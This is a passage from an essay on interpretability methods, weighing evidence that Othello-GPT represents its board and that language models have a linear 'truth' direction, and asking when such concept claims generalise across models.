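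Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree with at most four successive tests to predict its activation from the state of every square, the last move and which discs that move flipped. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

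They then tested whether the rules matter. For each square, they chose two patterns of discs that each make a move there legal, and removed the neurons whose rules matched the first pattern. If the rules are right, removing them should hurt the network's prediction when the first pattern makes the move legal, but not when the second does.

| Average effect of removing the neurons | First pattern | Second pattern (control) |
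|---|---|---|
| Drop in the move's probability, all 60 squares | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| Share of cases where the probability falls below 1% of its original value, all 60 squares | 5.8% | 1.5% |
| The same share for the 48 squares outside the middle | 7.7% | 0.76% |

The abstract reports an effect 5 to 10 times as large as in the control, but that holds only for some measures and only after leaving out the squares near the middle. Over all squares, the drop in probability was less than twice the drop in the control. The comparison with the control is still decent evidence that the neurons do what their rules describe. The result also suggests that the network has other ways of making the same predictions, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge.

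I don't think the objection refutes the claim that Othello-GPT represents the board. A concept claim is about which information the network has and uses, and a network could compute that information with one simple algorithm or with many narrow rules. The objection does rule out the stronger claim that the network has learned the rules of Othello in the compact form people write them in. Rules tied to particular squares could also fail in positions unlike the training games, so there is less reason to assume that the board representation transfers to those positions.

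A rule that ignores who owns a disc can help explain misrepresentation, because it can put the wrong state on the network's internal board, and that state is a mistake by the same standard that makes the other states correct. The usual interventions make a correct board wrong. A better test would start with positions where the probe shows a square in the wrong state and the network predicts an illegal move. It would then correct that square on the internal board and check whether the illegal prediction goes away.

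### Legal moves without a board

If the network always computed the legal moves from its representation of the board, that representation should be complete before the moves are. Nanda and colleagues tested this by comparing the earliest layer in which all 64 squares were correct with the earliest in which all the top predictions were legal. From about move 30 onwards, the predictions were sometimes all legal in an earlier layer than the one in which the board was correct, and this happened more often towards the end of the game. It still happened when they required only the squares that make each move legal to be correct.

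Late in a game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler method may be good enough. But editing the network's internal board in positions after move 30 still reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network was still using the board. The board is one of at least two ways the network finds legal moves.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested transfer in a different way. They reasoned that a network that organises games by their boards should use boards to generalise when it learns something new. Their test, in outline, is:

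1. Give every board a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the network on a small number of games with these labels.
3. Collect its predictions for other games.
4. Repeat with new random labels and compare the predictions for pairs of games.

Two games should always get the same prediction if they reach the same board, and should agree only about half the time, by chance, if they reach different boards. This experiment tests the partition view. Vafa and colleagues mention its advantage, which is that it doesn't matter whether one describes the board in terms of colours or owners.

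The study found that the networks generalised more by the set of legal next moves than by the board. They tended to treat two different boards as the same if both allowed the same moves.

The interventions and this result involve different tasks, so they don't necessarily conflict. Changing Othello-GPT's internal board changes the moves it predicts, but when the model learns an unrelated labelling, it relies more on something closer to its original objective. Similarly, Claude's unspoken "Spanish" affected some answers about a passage but not the passage's continuation. The claim should therefore be limited to Othello-GPT using the board to predict legal moves.

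On that narrower claim, the evidence for most criteria is good. An error rate below 1% on new games means there are few missed discs or false alarms. The games also reach their positions by many different routes, which is some evidence of invariance, though comparing games that reach the same board through different orders of moves would test it directly. The rival concept "black or white" fits worse, but "the set of legal moves" still fits better on some tasks. Stability across seeds is less certain, partly because Nanda and colleagues studied the same trained weights as Li and colleagues.

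### Truth in language models

It's much harder to say what it would mean for a language model to represent truth. No program can label every statement as true or false the way a program can work out the state of an Othello board. The model may also be wrong about a statement that people have labelled correctly.

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network to classify statements as true or false from a language model's activations. They tested it on topics that it hadn't seen in training, such as cities or chemical elements, and it was right 71% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. In Burns and colleagues' search for consistent and confident scores, the probe gives a statement x and its negation the probabilities p(x) and p(not x), and the two requirements become the two terms of a loss:

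(p(x) − (1 − p(not x)))² + min(p(x), p(not x))²

On average, the probe answered questions about 4 percentage points more accurately than the models did when asked directly.

Levinstein and Herrmann then trained Azaria and Mitchell's method on ordinary statements and tested it on a simple variation, the same kind of statement with a "not" in it. It did badly, sometimes worse than guessing. Burns and colleagues' method could satisfy its training objective almost perfectly on these statements while hardly beating chance at telling true from false.

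How can a probe for truth do worse than chance? Suppose the model's activation has two coordinates. The first is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The second is +1 if the statement would be true without the word "not", and −1 otherwise. A probe with the direction (1, 2) gives these scores:

| Statement | True? | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | (1, 1) | 3 |
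| Paris is in Japan | No | (−1, −1) | −3 |
| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | (1, −1) | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | No | (−1, 1) | 1 |

The probe is correct on the first two statements and wrong on the other two. The second coordinate is a rival concept, something like "Paris and France go together". If no training statement contains "not", the two coordinates are equal on every training statement, so the data give no reason to prefer one over the other.

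Bürger and colleagues reported in 2024 that real models have a two-dimensional structure much like this. As in Othello, one coordinate is the other multiplied by a third property, which here is whether the sentence contains a negation. In Othello, the linear probe for black and white failed immediately, so researchers looked for a better concept. But the truth probes worked, so nobody had a reason to doubt the concept until someone tried new inputs.

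Marks and Tegmark built datasets to distinguish between such rival explanations. They paired statements with their opposites, such as "larger than" with "smaller than", and found that probes trained on both generalised better. They also considered whether a truth probe might instead detect likely text. In some of their datasets, true statements tended to be less likely than false ones, so likelihood couldn't explain why the two groups were separate.

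They also intervened on the model by taking a direction from statements about cities and adding it while the model judged whether translations from Spanish were correct. Adding the direction made the model more inclined to call false translations true, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. A direction computed as the difference between average activations worked better for this than one from a standard linear probe, even though the two were about equally accurate as classifiers. The experiment tests both use and transfer, which makes it stronger than a test of either alone. But the model's task was to label statements as true or false, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model uses the same direction when it decides what to write in an ordinary answer.

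### When a truth direction would be a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein ask when an internal representation of truth would deserve to be called a belief, and they propose four criteria:

- Accuracy: it should be right about things one would expect the model to know.
- Coherence: it should treat related statements consistently. For example, "A and B" shouldn't get a higher probability than A.
- Uniformity: it should work in the same way across different subjects.
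- Use: the model should rely on it when producing its output.

Accuracy is close to the table's sensitivity criterion, and uniformity is close to its transfer criterion. Coherence has no counterpart in the table. It makes sense as a criterion for truth because statements have logical relations that squares on a board don't. But it counts as evidence only if the method wasn't already optimized for it. Burns and colleagues' probe is coherent about negation on its training data because the training rewards that. Coherence about "and" and "or" as well would be stronger evidence.

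The criteria allow for false beliefs. If a model has picked up a common misconception, a probe for its beliefs should classify the misconception as true, but a researcher who compares the probe only with the facts will count this as an error. To find out whether the probe or the model is mistaken, the researcher could collect statements where the probe disagrees with the facts and check which of the two the model's answers match. If the answers match the probe, and change when the researcher corrects the model's activations along the probe's direction, the direction represents what the model takes to be true. If the answers match the facts, the probe is inaccurate.

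Results from 2025 are mixed on how uniform truth directions are. Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on simple statements generalised well to logical combinations and to question answering. But not every model had a consistent truth direction, and more capable models tended to have clearer ones. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens found that probes transferred well between short conversations that end in a lie, but poorly to longer ones where the lie comes earlier. Adding the same fixed phrase to the end of every conversation greatly improved transfer, which suggests the information was still there and the probe was reading from the wrong place.

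Azizian and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion. They trained linear classifiers to detect whether a model's answer to a question was correct, and found that classifiers for different tasks had little in common and didn't transfer between tasks. The failure to transfer is more serious than the dissimilarity, which isn't surprising because many different directions can separate the same two groups.

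Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of concept. "This statement is true" and "the answer I just gave is correct" apply to the same sentence when the model states a fact, but they may not involve the same information. A model could detect a mistake in arithmetic from signs that have nothing to do with geography, such as how close its second choice was. If so, the concept of a correct answer might be several signs of error, one for each kind of task. I suspect larger models have a fairly general direction for the truth of simple factual statements. The evidence for a single direction that covers everything people call true is much weaker, and a lie detector would probably need that broader direction.

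### Does the same concept appear in other models?

Claims about "language models" usually rest on experiments with a few of them. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what it would mean for a finding to carry over from one to another. A particular model is the product of an architecture, a set of initial weights and a training dataset, and changing any of these gives a new case. Trott lists five ways in which a mechanism in one model could correspond to a mechanism in another:

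- Function: parts of both models do the same job.
- Position: those parts are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- Development: they appear at a similar point in training.
- Relations: they interact with other parts of the model in the same way.
- Configuration: they occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activations.

Trott tested the second and third on a very simple mechanism, attention heads that attend to the previous token. He measured the average share of attention each head gives that token in four sizes of Pythia, with nine seeds per size, at 16 points in training. In all four sizes, strong heads appeared after roughly 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation in each model's strongest head. The heads' positions varied much more. Larger models also developed these heads earlier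 and to a greater degree.

So two models' mechanisms can be "the same" in development but differ in position. Trott adds that an attention pattern is necessary but not sufficient evidence for a head's function. The models also share training data and belong to one family, which probably makes them look more alike than models in general.

There's good evidence that the same function appears in different Othello networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* reports that a linear probe for "mine" and "yours" works even in a one-layer transformer. *MetaOthello* (2026) studied networks trained on a mixture of Othello-like games. Adding a board direction from one game's probe was nearly as effective in the other game as adding one from that game's own probe, which suggests that the network uses one representation for both.

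In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) argue that their results give considerably better evidence than the probes did that the models have learned the layout of the board. They trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Mistral, and looked for a linear map that aligns one model's activations with another's. After the mapping, the average cosine similarity was between 69% and 97%.

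I'm not convinced. The similarity scores come from models trained on only 20,000 games. On the random games, those models' top predictions were illegal 24% to 38% of the time, so they could hardly have shared an accurate representation of the board. The activations also come from the last layer, where I'd expect models to resemble each other just because they predict the same moves. And for some pairs, a map learned without knowing which positions correspond scored higher than one learned from matched positions (97% against 79% for Bart and Mistral on the random games). That's odd if the score measures how well two models agree about the same position. Comparing untrained models, or positions with the same legal moves but different boards, would make the results easier to interpret.

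The truth results carry over less reliably from one model to another if Bao and colleagues are right that only some models have a consistent truth direction. That wouldn't count against the direction in the models that have one, because a network can use a concept that no other network has. The stability row should therefore mean rerunning the method with new seeds first, and retraining the model with new seeds only when the claim is about models in general.

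### Whether a concept has to pass every test

Most of the criteria can be met to different degrees, as can Herrmann and Levinstein's. They say that the better a representation meets their criteria, the more useful it is to think of it as a belief. No real feature will have perfect precision or transfer to every input, and it would be silly to deny that Othello-GPT represents the board just because it gets a few squares wrong.

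But one shouldn't add up the scores on the criteria. If a tenth of the statements contain "not", a truth probe that is right about every ordinary statement and wrong about every negated one will be 90% accurate. The probe has found the wrong concept, but its 10% error rate looks like noise. Similarly, if the claim is that the model uses the concept, excellent sensitivity can't make up for a lack of evidence about use.

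The required criteria therefore depend on the claim. To claim that a concept is readable, it's enough to define it and beat the right controls on the inputs in question. A claim that an item detects the concept also requires specificity, invariance and a comparison with rivals. A claim that the model uses the concept requires an intervention, and enough of the other kinds of evidence to know what the intervention changed. Transfer needs to be shown only across the claimed range, and a direction that works only on short factual statements can still be useful.

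The definition of a concept doesn't have to be a familiar word, although requiring a stated concept does seem to favour those we already have words for. The first Othello probes show the problem with starting from a familiar idea. For an example of an unfamiliar concept, one of the queries that Singh and colleagues use is "C0 is blank AND D1 is theirs AND E2 is mine". Nobody would have thought of this as a concept, but anyone can check whether a board fits it. Nanda and colleagues also found that the network represents which discs the last move flipped, which they hadn't expected it to need.

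Trott suggests that mechanisms defined in the model's own terms may be better candidates for general findings. His example is induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. People have no everyday concept for this operation, but it is useful for predicting text, which may be why it appears in so many models.

A property that nobody can yet check, such as the undescribed chemical structure that AlphaFold might rely on, is a harder case. Researchers could still define it provisionally as whatever activates a certain direction, predict how the model will sort new proteins, and test whether removing the direction makes the model worse. They'd have trouble detecting misrepresentation, because nobody could look at a protein and tell that the model was wrong about it. They could search for changes to the direction that improve the model's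 predictions for particular proteins, and then look for what those proteins have in common.
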